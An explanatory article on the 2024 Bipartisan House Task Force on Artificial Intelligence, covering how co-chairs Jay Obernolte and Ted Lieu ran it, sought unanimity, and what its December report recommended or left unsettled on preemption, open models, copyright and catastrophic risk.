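# Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu and the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI

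## What was the House AI task force, and who led it?

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives, half Republicans and half Democrats, who spent most of 2024 studying what Congress should do about AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was its co-chair. In December 2024 the task force delivered a long report that members of both parties had agreed on.

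Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House and leader of its Republican majority, and Hakeem Jeffries, leader of the Democratic minority, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. Each appointed twelve members. According to the announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), the group would seek to write a comprehensive report with "guiding principles, forward-looking recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals", in consultation with the House's committees. Its wider purpose was to explore how the United States could keep its lead in AI while considering "guardrails", meaning legal or technical limits intended to prevent harm. The two leaders gave no deadline. Johnson's office did not immediately reply when a reporter asked when the group would first meet and how long it would have, according to Courthouse News Service's *House stands up new task force to tackle AI policy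 issues* (2024).

### What the task force could and could not do

After a member introduces a House bill, the Speaker usually refers it to a committee of jurisdiction, the standing committee with authority to write bills on that subject. The committee may hold hearings, rewrite the text and vote on it, or it may do nothing. The full House usually votes only on bills that a committee has sent forward, and a bill still unfinished when the two-year Congress ends has to start over.

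In June 2023, Lieu introduced a bill to create a national commission on AI. The text of U.S. Congress' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) shows that it went to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the same day, and LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023), an entry in a bill-tracking database, lists no later action. A data privacy bill got further in the previous Congress. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it with bipartisan support, but the session ended before the full House could vote, according to a May 2023 Washington Post profile of Obernolte, who hoped to see a new version pass.

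The task force could recommend a law, but it could not amend a bill or send one to the House floor. According to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*, it would write a report, not legislation. Its members could still introduce bills and sat on the committees that would receive them, so the group could influence legislation only through those members and the two leaders who had appointed them.

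Some members hoped for more than a study. Shortly before the launch, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, said one of its main goals would be to go through the 191 AI bills then pending in Congress and pick five to ten that could pass that year, MeriTalk reported. The phrase "bipartisan policy proposals" was broad enough to cover that work. Obernolte later wanted a body with firmer standing, and in February 2025 he told a reporter that he was pushing for an AI select committee, according to Axios' *What we're hearing Obernolte on AI, approps and more* (2025). The House creates a select committee for a single subject, and its work can cut across the standing committees.

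### Why the leaders chose this form

Efforts to pass AI legislation had stalled by February 2024, despite a year of high-level forums and proposals, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). President Joe Biden had already signed an executive order on AI risks in October 2023. In January 2024, a fake robocall imitating Biden's voice was used to try to dissuade people from voting in New Hampshire's Democratic primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission declared calls with AI-generated voices illegal.

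In their launch statements, Johnson and Jeffries called for the parties to work together, but neither explained why he preferred a task force to working through the regular committees. Part of the reason may be that AI affects medicine, banking, defence, schools and elections, which different committees handle. Johnson's predecessor, Kevin McCarthy, had made this point in 2023, when he invited members of both parties to briefings by AI experts. He told Fox News that members could learn more "before we're doing any legislation", and that "it doesn't matter what committee you're on". A task force let the House continue that education in a more organised way. It probably also helped that no committee chair had to give up any authority.

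An informal bipartisan Senate group under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had already held closed-door "AI Insight Forums" in autumn 2023 and was preparing its own policy framework when the House task force began, as DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI task force* noted. The senators released their roadmap in May 2024.

Relations between the parties in the House were poor at the time. Members had removed McCarthy as Speaker in October 2023, and disputes over border security and foreign aid had held up other business. But in a statement in FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*, Beyer called AI "a bright spot of good faith cooperation between the parties" and said he was determined to help keep it that way.

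### The members

The equal split, with twelve members from each party, was a concession by the majority. On most House committees, the majority party has more seats and can approve a text without votes from the other party. Neither party could have done that on the task force.

Johnson and Jeffries chose members who represented key committees of jurisdiction, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson. The task force had no legislative power, so a recommendation on banking or health care would need supporters on the committee that wrote those laws. Many of the members also belonged to the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, an informal group for representatives interested in AI. Seven of the 24 represented districts in California, home to much of the AI industry.

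The members' politics varied widely. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, one of the best-known figures on the Democratic left, served alongside Michael Cloud of Texas, a member of the conservative House Freedom Caucus. Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning while serving in Congress. Four other members played a part in later events: Democrats Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, and Republican Scott Franklin of Florida.

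### Jay Obernolte

Obernolte earned a master's degree in artificial intelligence long before he entered politics. The congressional biography in Voteview's *OBERNOLTE, Jay (1970-)* lists a bachelor's degree from the California Institute of Technology in 1992 and the master's from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1997. He told The Washington Post that he had worked on natural language processing, which helps computers handle human language, and on computer vision, which self-driving cars now use. In a May 2023 opinion article, *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, Obernolte (2023) described himself as the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in the field.

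Jay Obernolte started his video game company, FarSight Studios, in a college dorm room in 1990, according to his campaign. He was still working towards a doctorate at UCLA when a football game he had programmed for the Sega Genesis became a hit, and he chose the company over the degree. His first public office was a seat on the airport board in Big Bear, a mountain town where he kept a plane. He later became mayor and then a state legislator, and won his seat in Congress in 2020.

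By 2023 he was vice chair of the AI Caucus. That July, he and the caucus's other leaders, two Democrats and a Republican, proposed a shared national infrastructure of computing power and data for AI research, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Research Infrastructure Gains Bipartisan Congress Support* (2023). It was meant to give university researchers and students access to tools they could not otherwise afford. He had also introduced a bill to make it easier for the Defense Department to buy AI-powered cybersecurity systems.

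Obernolte worried about the loss of privacy, AI's power to predict and influence what people do, its use in cybercrime, and large companies hoarding the data needed to train it. He liked to say that the biggest risk from AI was not an army of evil robots with red laser eyes. He opposed a pause in development, and he opposed writing rules before Congress had worked out which risks were serious. "If you don't understand what you're trying to protect against," he told the Post, "you can't create regulations that enact that protection."

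He and Lieu disagreed widely on other questions. Three days after taking office in January 2021, Obernolte voted against certifying the presidential election results in Arizona and Pennsylvania, and then voted against impeaching Donald Trump over the attack on the Capitol. Lieu was one of the House members who argued for Trump's conviction in the Senate trial that followed. Obernolte's overall record was more moderate than those votes suggest. Voteview, a project that places members of Congress on a scale by their votes, put him to the left of 87 per cent of House Republicans.

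### Ted Lieu

Lieu studied computer science at Stanford and was one of the first members of Congress to call publicly for AI regulation after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Lieu (2023) opened *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, a January article in The New York Times, with a paragraph about killer robots and biased algorithms, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Three days later he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had drafted from a short prompt. It only expressed support for Congress paying attention to AI, but it was the first federal legislation written by an AI system, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

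In the Times article, Lieu also called for a dedicated federal agency to regulate AI. He had spent more than two years working with his staff and outside experts on one bill about police use of facial recognition, and concluded that Congress could never pass a separate law for every use of AI. He argued that an agency could move faster than Congress, employ specialists, and reverse decisions that turned out to be wrong. His precedent was the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines although nobody fully understands how they act on millions of different bodies. He accepted that Congress would not go from almost no regulation to a whole new agency in one vote, so he proposed starting with a commission to advise on how to build one.

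That became the National AI Commission Act, which Lieu introduced in June 2023 with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who later served on the task force. The commission would have had 20 members from computer science, industry, labour, government and civil society, with the two parties sharing the appointments (Office of Ted Lieu, *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations*, 2023). It would have reviewed existing AI regulation, developed a framework for sorting uses of AI by risk, and recommended any new office needed. Lieu said members of Congress had to be humble about how much they did not know (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill*, 2023). That year he also co-sponsored a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own (Selvin, *Congressman Ted Lieu*,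 2023).

Like this commission, the task force was advisory and split its seats equally between the parties. But Lieu had wanted outside experts to do the work, whereas Johnson and Jeffries gave it to elected politicians, who would have to vote on any resulting legislation. The leaders also did not instruct the task force to consider a new agency.

### What each man said at the start

The future chair and co-chair had already disagreed, mainly about the agency. Lieu told The Washington Post in February 2023 that a general agency would be more effective than regulating AI "in every discrete instance in which it is used". Obernolte told the Post that it would be wrong to hand the whole issue to the bureaucracy. He thought Congress should write the rules and keep updating them, and leave federal agencies to fill in the details. His office declined to say whether he would support Lieu's commission.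 Both men said they were working together, and Lieu doubted that they disagreed about the result, saying the question was how to go about regulating AI.

When the task force began, Obernolte promised a report setting out what rules and steps by Congress would protect consumers and also "foster continued investment and innovation". Lieu, who called himself a "recovering Computer Science major", said the question was "how to ensure AI benefits society instead of harming us", and added that this would not be an easy, quick or one-time task. Neither man mentioned an agency. Their statements are compatible, but Obernolte treated protection and investment as two goals that one set of rules had to serve, while Lieu asked first whether the technology would do good or harm.

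The leaders who had appointed them differed in a similar way. Johnson wanted Congress to consider carefully "what guardrails may be needed", while Jeffries said that "certain guardrails must be put in place". The joint announcement followed Johnson's more cautious wording, referring to guardrails "that may be appropriate", so the members began work before the leaders had decided whether new limits were necessary.

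Obernolte was chair and Lieu co-chair, in line with the House custom that the majority party holds the chair, although the announcement described the two as leading the group jointly. But when Johnson received the report that December, he thanked both men as "Co-Chairs", in a statement included in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

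## How did Obernolte and Lieu run the task force and seek agreement?

Soon after the launch, Lieu told reporters he would meet Obernolte to align their goals and set a schedule, Axios reported. Over the next ten months, the task force held 25 hearings and roundtables, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). Its 24 members came from 20 House committees and heard from more than 100 experts, the two men said in a joint statement in the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026).

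### Meetings and witnesses

The members set much of the agenda. In Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, Obernolte described their first meeting, which was held in Speaker Johnson's office. Some members worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, and their use in elections. Others raised unfair bias in AI systems, or intellectual property. They also discussed whether the United States should license AI broadly, an approach Obernolte attributed to Europe, or give more power to the agencies that already regulated each field. He planned to turn the members' concerns into the "pillars" of the report and hold a hearing or two on each.

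Appendix II of the final report lists the sessions and speakers. The task force held panels on particular subjects, roundtables with AI executives and researchers, and meetings with executive branch officials.

One panel dealt with open and closed models. Anyone can download and modify an open model, but users can reach a closed model only through the company that controls it. The speakers came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; Hugging Face, whose website hosts open models; the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation; and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mozilla (2024) confirmed that its representative, Nik Marda, had spoken to the members about the benefits and risks of both kinds of model. Mozilla and Hugging Face had their own reasons to favour openness, and none of the four organisations sold a closed model, so any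 balance on the panel had to come from the two research groups.

The members heard about civil rights from Maya Wiley and Damon Hewitt, who each led a major civil rights organisation, and from Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who was wary of new AI regulation. At House hearings, the majority party usually picks most of the witnesses. The task force had a Republican chair, but two of these three speakers came from groups whose views on discrimination were closer to the Democrats'.

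The roundtables included the companies that were missing from the panel on open models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part. Other participants included Marc Andreessen, an investor who had argued in 2023 that slowing AI down would cost lives, and Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute had called that year for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Obernolte opposed a pause, but he and Lieu gave the members a chance to question one of its best-known supporters. The list of participants does not show whether any of them changed a member's mind.

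### Closed doors

Obernolte told Fox News that he kept the first meeting private so that members would feel comfortable asking questions that "might expose a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". He was inclined to start with closed sessions, where witnesses could also speak more freely, and to hold more formal public ones later.

There is little record of the public phase, if it took place. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at a session on state AI laws. In the podcast *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report* (2024), by Frazier, Thierer and Patja, he said the members took testimony in private and in many cases stayed for several hours to listen and debate.

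Obernolte avoided running meetings by seniority and party, as Congress usually does, Bloomberg Government reported. At a standard House hearing, members speak for about five minutes each, alternating between the parties and usually starting with the most senior. Many use their time to make a speech for the cameras. Darrell Issa, a California Republican on the task force, said that Obernolte did not "push his conclusions" despite his expertise, and encouraged colleagues to learn for themselves.

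MeriTalk reported that Obernolte told an event on 5 March that the task force's purpose was to create a regulatory framework to which Congress could then add separate pieces of legislation. He insisted that the purpose was "not education", because the AI Caucus had already spent a year on that. This is slightly at odds with his explanation that month for the closed doors, which was that members were afraid of exposing their ignorance. Those members still had things to learn, so the task force seems to have both educated them and worked on the framework.

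Meeting in private also meant that voters could not see what their representatives asked, who disagreed with whom, or how the members treated witnesses they did not like.

### What the co-chairs wanted

Both men expected Congress to regulate AI in pieces over many years. Lieu said that neither he nor Obernolte believed in "one 5,000-page bill that's done one time", and that they expected bills on different topics each year, according to Axios. At the March event, Obernolte predicted "a bunch of bills every year for the next 10 years". He contrasted this with the EU AI Act, the European Union's comprehensive AI law. He called it a 3,000-page bill, although the published act is less than 150 pages, and argued that the next big change in AI would force the Europeans to start over.

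The approach of passing a few bills a year was a change of emphasis for Lieu, who had called for a new agency in 2023. It did not rule out an agency later, but it meant Congress would write the rules for now, which was closer to Obernolte's position.

Obernolte wanted every bill to address a specific harm. In March he called regulating for the sake of regulating "a fool's errand" and said the goal should be to reduce harm to consumers and society. He repeated the warning in November in WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI*, adding that too many rules would hurt small companies, which could not afford the lawyers that Apple and Google had. The list of feared harms, which he called "the parade of horribles", included disinformation, threats to national security, AI that could get around protections for private data, and online fraud. The members would decide which of these the government had a responsibility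 to prevent, and then recommend how. Obernolte wanted to deal with immediate harms quickly and take more time over those that Congress did not yet understand.

He also said Congress would have to choose very soon between treating AI as special, with "a brand-new bureaucracy", and giving existing regulators the tools and testing standards to handle AI in their own fields. His wording left little doubt that he preferred the second option, known as sectoral regulation, and by November he was telling WTOP that the task force would recommend it. His main example was the Food and Drug Administration, which had already processed more than a thousand applications involving AI and medical devices. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat, agreed with him that the United States should avoid what they saw as the EU's onerous bureaucracy.

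Lieu talked more about work that private companies would not do. He told Axios in September that few of them would spend much on AI safety research because there was not much money in it. He was also concerned that a handful of companies owned the computing power needed for advanced research, and asked his audience to imagine a physicist's position if five companies owned every particle accelerator. On AI bias in hiring, he said Congress could rely on existing employment law or ban companies from using a system until it had passed certain checks, but he did not choose between the two.

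Obernolte also wanted public computing power, so that the most advanced research would not all happen in secret at private companies. The bill he most wanted to pass was the CREATE AI Act, which the AI Caucus leaders had proposed in 2023 to provide shared research infrastructure. It would make permanent a pilot programme that the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024. Democrats worried about corporate control could support the bill, as could Republicans worried about access for academics and entrepreneurs.

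In September Obernolte said the members had just discussed 13 bills that they might support, all of which he thought could become law that year, MeriTalk reported. The CREATE AI Act was at the top of the list. In 2024 Congress passed neither that bill nor a law against using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, which Obernolte thought everyone should be able to agree on. Early the next year he said Congress "ran out of legislative runway", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Obernolte Optimistic CREATE AI Act Can Clear Congress*.

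### The hoped-for election law

Early in 2024, Obernolte had hoped for quick action on elections. In an interview with Elkind (2024), published on 4 March as *House AI task force chair signals push for legislative measures*, he said he thought Congress could mitigate the short-term threats from AI that year. Asked for details, he pointed to the coming election and the use of AI to spread false information about candidates. He said "we should all be able to agree" that this was bad for society and a possible threat to people's trust in democracy. He did not name a bill or promise that one would pass, but he said that meetings and reports would do no good by themselves and that "we need to actually pass things".

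On 21 March, two task force members, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act. The bill would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to work out how to identify and label content made by AI. It would also require AI developers and online platforms to disclose such content, according to MeriTalk.

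According to the R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part II*, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on AI in federal elections during the 118th Congress, and most made no progress. Three advanced in the Senate, but none reached the floor. In May the Senate Rules Committee approved one bill banning materially deceptive election content made with AI and another requiring political advertisements to disclose the use of AI. Democrats voted for both and Republicans voted against them, partly because of concerns about free speech. Only the third bill, which called for voluntary guidelines to help election officials deal with AI, had Republican support.

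In September, less than two months before the election, two House Republicans and two House Democrats, none of them on the task force, announced another bill. It would have banned campaigns and outside groups from using AI to impersonate their rivals, and given the Federal Election Commission clear authority to enforce the ban. Two of the sponsors, Brian Fitzpatrick and Adam Schiff, admitted that it was unlikely to pass that year, though they expected little opposition, according to ABC News' *Congress is gridlocked. These members are convinced AI legislation could break through*.

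Federal agencies did slightly more than Congress. The Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI but said the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used. The Federal Communications Commission fined the creator of the fake Biden robocall $6 million.

In March Obernolte had described a harm that both parties disliked, but by November he was talking about how hard it was to write a law against it. He told WTOP that everyone could agree it was wrong to make a politician appear to say something he had never said. But an opponent might use AI to create a picture of Darth Vader with an arm around him and call it parody, and Obernolte accepted that free speech was at stake. He thought the law might have to depend on whether a reasonable person would believe the picture was real.

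### Working across party lines

Obernolte wanted support from both parties because a law passed by only one might not last. He told Elkind that companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a single model and would not keep investing if the rules changed whenever a different party took power.

Obernolte and Lieu therefore wanted a unanimous report. In September Obernolte said both of them considered it important that Johnson, Jeffries and every member of the task force sign off on it, and that they would use the rest of the year if necessary, according to MeriTalk. The parties had equal numbers of members, so neither could outvote the other, but under the co-chairs' standard a single member could hold up the report.

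They also tried to help the members get to know each other. In the spring Obernolte invited them to dinner at his home on Capitol Hill, a habit from his time in the California legislature. Beyer said that Obernolte wanted a comfortable atmosphere free of politics. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told Bloomberg Government that he had created "a pretty collaborative environment" in which people could share thoughtful views. Her praise is more credible than most because she had little to gain politically from complimenting a Republican chair.

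At the September event, Lieu called the task force's hearings "very bipartisan" and said that members were engaged and asked insightful questions. In the same answer, he said there was "a lot of chaos" in a Republican-controlled Congress, where some members were threatening another government shutdown. When Axios suggested that Republican leaders had rejected almost all AI legislation, he replied that only one of them had made such statements, that it was unclear what the others thought, and that everything in politics seems impossible until it happens.

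When the report came out in December, Lieu called Obernolte "my friend" and said that finding consensus across party lines was "not easy", especially on a subject as complex as AI. He said the members had done their best with the information they had, but acknowledged that "we don't know what we don't know", according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries.

Obernolte told a conference in March 2025 that the task force had convinced him that bipartisan consensus on AI "is something that Congress is capable of", according to Tech Brew's *Policymakers weigh in on the future of US AI regulation*. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, was less sure that the group had settled much. "The more questions we asked, the more questions we had," he said in The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*. He saw the report as a starting point and said that members of both parties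 wanted the work to continue.

Nearly all of this comes from people who helped produce the report and had good reason to praise it. Some of it is easy to confirm. The task force adopted the report unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, and its members included politicians as far apart as Ocasio-Cortez and Michael Cloud of the House Freedom Caucus. But nobody outside the room can check how open or friendly the discussions were. Thierer, who was a witness rather than a member, also thought the co-chairs had brought out the best in bipartisan policymaking, but he shared Obernolte's preference for light, flexible regulation and liked most of the result.

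Agreement was probably easier because the task force had no bills to vote on. Members could endorse a general recommendation and still disagree later about definitions, penalties and enforcement. The demand for unanimity may also have made the recommendations less specific, because the simplest way to satisfy a member who objected was to make the wording vaguer. Thierer did not blame the co-chairs' standard, but he said that the report avoided some of the hardest questions and that recommending a study was Congress's "lazy out" when it reached an impasse. His main example was state AI laws, which he wanted Congress to override, so he was partly complaining that the members had not taken his advice.

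Senators also produced a bipartisan AI roadmap that year, but the Senate Rules Committee divided along party lines when it voted on election bills that set binding limits. Republicans supported only the bill with voluntary guidelines. This suggests that the House members, too, would have found it harder to stay united if they had been writing law. Agreement would still have been possible sometimes, since Eshoo and Dunn had agreed on a bill with binding disclosure rules within weeks of joining the task force, although only the two of them had to agree.

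## What did the members agree on, and what did they leave unsettled?

The task force published its 273-page report on 17 December 2024. The report has seven guiding principles and fifteen chapters, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). Some accounts give 85 recommendations, probably because the co-chairs' letter in at least one circulated copy has that number, though its body has 89.

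The chapters cover the government's own use of AI, federal preemption, data privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and jobs, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed systems, energy, small business, agriculture, health care and financial services. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) summarised each chapter in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*.

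Some of the recommendations were fairly specific. The members wanted federal agencies to disclose how they used AI, including the data and software involved. They called for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons and urged the House Armed Services Committee to lead the hearings, The Washington Times (2024) reported. They also thought data centres should pay for any new energy infrastructure they needed, according to *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*, an article by NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies.

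In many other recommendations, the members asked Congress only to support, promote or look into something. In the privacy chapter, for example, they described companies collecting data from the internet against websites' terms of use, and others changing their privacy policies so they could train AI on their customers' data. They noted that the United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law. But they did not say what companies should stop doing, and recommended only that Congress promote access to data "in privacy-enhanced ways" and that privacy laws be general and apply to any technology.

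The members agreed more easily on public spending. They recommended making the National AI Research Resource permanent, as the CREATE AI Act would have done, according to Augusta Free Press' *House task force on AI releases first report of recommendations*. Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute analyst who had testified to the task force, called research funding "a love fest", because members of both parties like to bring projects to their districts. He also expected wide agreement on energy, farming and health care, but thought the finance chapter was vaguer because the subject divided the members more, according to Frazier and colleagues.

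### The principles behind the compromise

Three of the seven principles were aims that few in Congress would oppose: promoting innovation, protecting people from AI's risks and harms, and helping the government use AI. The other four dealt with how Congress should regulate, and most of the compromise depended on them.

One was to ask whether an AI problem was new. Some problems exist only because AI can do things nothing could do before, while others are old problems that AI has changed or made worse. Thierer's example of a new problem was the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, which older laws did not fully cover. His examples of old problems were driverless cars and medical software, because regulators already had long experience with cars and medical devices. This test gave Republicans a reason to reject laws that duplicated existing ones. Democrats could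 use it to insist that existing civil rights and consumer laws still applied when a company used AI, and to argue for new laws where the old ones fell short.

The members also endorsed sectoral regulation, as Obernolte had said they would. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) gives the example of rules that would govern how doctors use AI to advise and treat patients, but would cover only the harms that other laws had missed. Republicans could support sectoral regulation because it did not require a new bureaucracy. Democrats got a recommendation that regulators have the expertise and resources to deal with AI in their own fields, including when it discriminated against people.

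Lieu gave up more than Obernolte on the question of a new AI agency, at least for the time being. In 2023 he had cited the Food and Drug Administration as a model for one. The members now treated the FDA as evidence that existing regulators could handle AI, and concluded that it would be easier to give those regulators AI expertise than to build an agency that understood every industry. NetChoice probably went too far in saying that the members had "unequivocally rejected" a new agency, since they also wanted Congress to keep revising its approach as the technology changed.

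The incremental approach, which both co-chairs had favoured from the start, let members agree on a method while hoping for different results. At the press conference for the report, Obernolte said it would be "foolish to assume that we know enough about AI" to finish legislating on it with one large bill. Members who wanted little regulation could accept a slow process because Congress might never get to the rules they disliked. Those who wanted more could see each bill as a step towards the next.

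The last of these principles was to keep humans at the centre of AI policy. In the civil rights chapter, this meant keeping people involved in important decisions and telling users when AI affected them. In the chapter on education and jobs, it meant training workers, since the members expected AI to assist people more often than replace them in most jobs. According to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*, they also wrote about human freedom. A Republican could read that as a warning about government control, and a Democrat as a warning about employers and technology companies.

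Republicans made concessions too. By signing the report, all twelve Republicans on the task force accepted that AI could discriminate because of its design, its training data or the way people used it. The members recommended that agencies understand how this happened and protect people from it. But they did not recommend banning biased systems or requiring companies to test their systems for bias before selling them.

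### One question from start to finish: federal preemption

In 2024 the states were acting on AI much faster than Congress. Colorado passed a law in May to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, Connecticut nearly passed a similar one, and Texas was considering its own. California's legislature approved safety rules for the most powerful models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. By December the states were considering more than 700 AI measures, according to Thierer.

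Congress can override state laws in several ways through federal preemption. Suppose a federal law required companies to test their hiring software for bias once a year. If that requirement were a floor, a state could require a test every three months, but if it were a ceiling, the state could not require more than the annual test. Congress could also impose one set of rules on every state or, for a fixed period, bar states from regulating AI.

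The task force invited four speakers to discuss this. Thierer wanted Congress to override many state laws, and Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was undecided. The other two were Woodrow Hartzog, a Boston University law professor who favoured firm legal limits on technology companies, and Lori Wallach, a longtime critic of trade agreements that restrict governments' power to regulate. Hartzog's and Wallach's earlier work suggests they were more sympathetic to state rules than Thierer was.

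Thierer argued that because AI services cross state borders, a company might have to obey dozens of contradictory state laws. Like Obernolte, he worried that small companies could not afford the lawyers, so he thought a patchwork of state laws would protect the largest companies from competition, an outcome members of both parties said they wanted to avoid. He asked the task force for a ceiling, because a floor would let states keep adding requirements.

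When the members asked whether Congress should override state AI laws, Harper replied, "Hello from the mushy middle," as he recalled in *AI Regulation, Preemption, and Democracy* (2024). He thought state governments were more democratic because they were closer to voters, but he also thought that separate state AI laws would make the national market less efficient. He had doubted that Congress should pass a national privacy law, because he did not expect it to improve people's privacy and thought it would shift still more power from the states to Washington. AI seemed different to him because it was a set of tools, and he was "more inclined toward preemption" there. He preferred that both Congress and the states regulate harmful results, whatever technology caused them.

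Thierer said the members gave his proposal "a very icy reception". He said that Obernolte had made preemption a priority "from day one" and that even Lieu "kind of gets this", but that few of their colleagues were interested. Harper also had the impression that preemption particularly interested Obernolte. Thierer's brief remark is the only evidence of Lieu's view, and it does not show that Lieu would have voted for a ceiling. Thierer said he had read nearly all of the more than 100 AI bills then before Congress and could not remember one that mentioned preemption.

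In the finished chapter, the members found that preemption raised complex legal and policy questions, and that Congress could use it to set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. They accepted that state laws could suit local needs and allow experiments that would be harder to run nationally. The chapter's only recommendation was that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI in different sectors.

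The chair had a clear preference and, if Thierer was right, the co-chair had some sympathy with it, but neither put it in the report. They had promised not to publish without everyone's agreement, which they did not have on this subject. Many conservatives, including Harper, want companies to have one national market but also want Washington to leave the states alone, so the disagreement was not simply between Republicans and Democrats.

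The members' other conclusions made preemption harder to settle. They wanted Congress to regulate AI gradually, over many years, so there was no broad federal law to replace the state ones. People might go without protection if Congress overrode the state laws before the federal rules were ready, but companies would face the patchwork that Thierer feared if it waited. A study did not resolve this, although Congress would at least have learned from it which laws it was thinking of overriding. The question came back within months, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress.

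### Open models and copyright

The members were more definite about open models. The main question was whether companies should be free to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, since a developer cannot take them back. The members thought publishing weights helped research and let smaller companies compete, but could also help criminals and foreign rivals and make it easier to produce sexual images of children.

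The members concluded that there was "currently limited evidence that open models should be restricted". They recommended continuing to study the risks, including whether such models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The word "currently" let members who were worried about security return to the subject if better evidence appeared. In the meantime, companies could keep publishing their models, as supporters of openness wanted. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposes most AI regulation, called the findings excellent in *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*.

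This was possible partly because members of both parties had allies who agreed with the finding. Thierer said some conservatives still saw open software as a security risk, but others had come to like it because it weakened the big technology companies. The Biden administration had also published a report that was cautious about restrictions.

On copyright, the members largely left the main dispute to the courts. Writers, artists and news publishers were suing AI companies for training on their work without permission, and the companies argued that the law allowed it. With so many cases pending, the members made no recommendation on whether companies needed permission or had to pay. They acknowledged that creators often could not find out whether a company had used their work, and they worried that strict rules might lead developers to move abroad. But they said Congress should clarify how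 intellectual property law applied to AI, and they considered ways for people to protect their faces and voices from deepfakes.

Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty, thought this was exactly the wrong conclusion. She argued that lawsuits could take years, and by then an industry would have grown up around the unlicensed use of other people's work. The members had noted that enforcing such rights on a large scale could be extremely difficult. Radsch replied that working out the calories in food had not been easy either, but the government still made food companies do it. Her comments appear in Iyer and Hendrix (2024), *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, a collection of fifteen responses.

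Her argument about delay is strong, because courts can only decide whether a company broke the existing law, and changing that law is up to Congress. Still, the members had a better reason to wait on copyright than on preemption. Judges were already working on the copyright question and would produce some answer, but only Congress was going to settle the conflict between state and federal AI laws.

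### Catastrophic risk and the subjects left for later

None of the fifteen chapters is about catastrophic risk from advanced AI or the possibility that people could lose control of it. The members did address some catastrophic dangers, such as AI that could help someone build a biological weapon, and they supported more research into testing AI systems. But they did not propose licences for the most powerful models, and they said little about limiting the computing power companies could use to train them.

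People with opposite views on AI risk liked parts of the report. Neil Chilson, who had spoken to the members about civil rights and now led AI policy at the Abundance Institute, praised them for rejecting "alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios". Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for strict rules on advanced AI. He was pleased that the members had recognised some risks as "truly new for AI" and wanted more investment in standards, testing and research. Thierer was as dismissive of doom scenarios as Chilson, but he thought the report left the task force's position on AI safety ambiguous. His reading fits the text better than Chilson's, because the members neither endorsed the fears about advanced AI nor explained why those fears were wrong.

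They put several other subjects in an appendix of areas for future exploration. These included antitrust, election integrity and export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and other technology to countries such as China. Radsch was surprised to find antitrust there, because so few companies controlled the chips, data and computing power that AI developers need. Lieu had made a similar point about computing power in September. Obernolte had hoped to deal with AI in elections first, but nine months later the task force had postponed it.

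### Critics, supporters and the task force's answer

Most of the groups that responded that week praised parts of the report, but many thought its remedies were too weak. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said the members had described real harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs, but offered "few meaningful policy recommendations" for dealing with them. She thought they were too eager for AI to spread, even in fields where nobody had shown it worked well.

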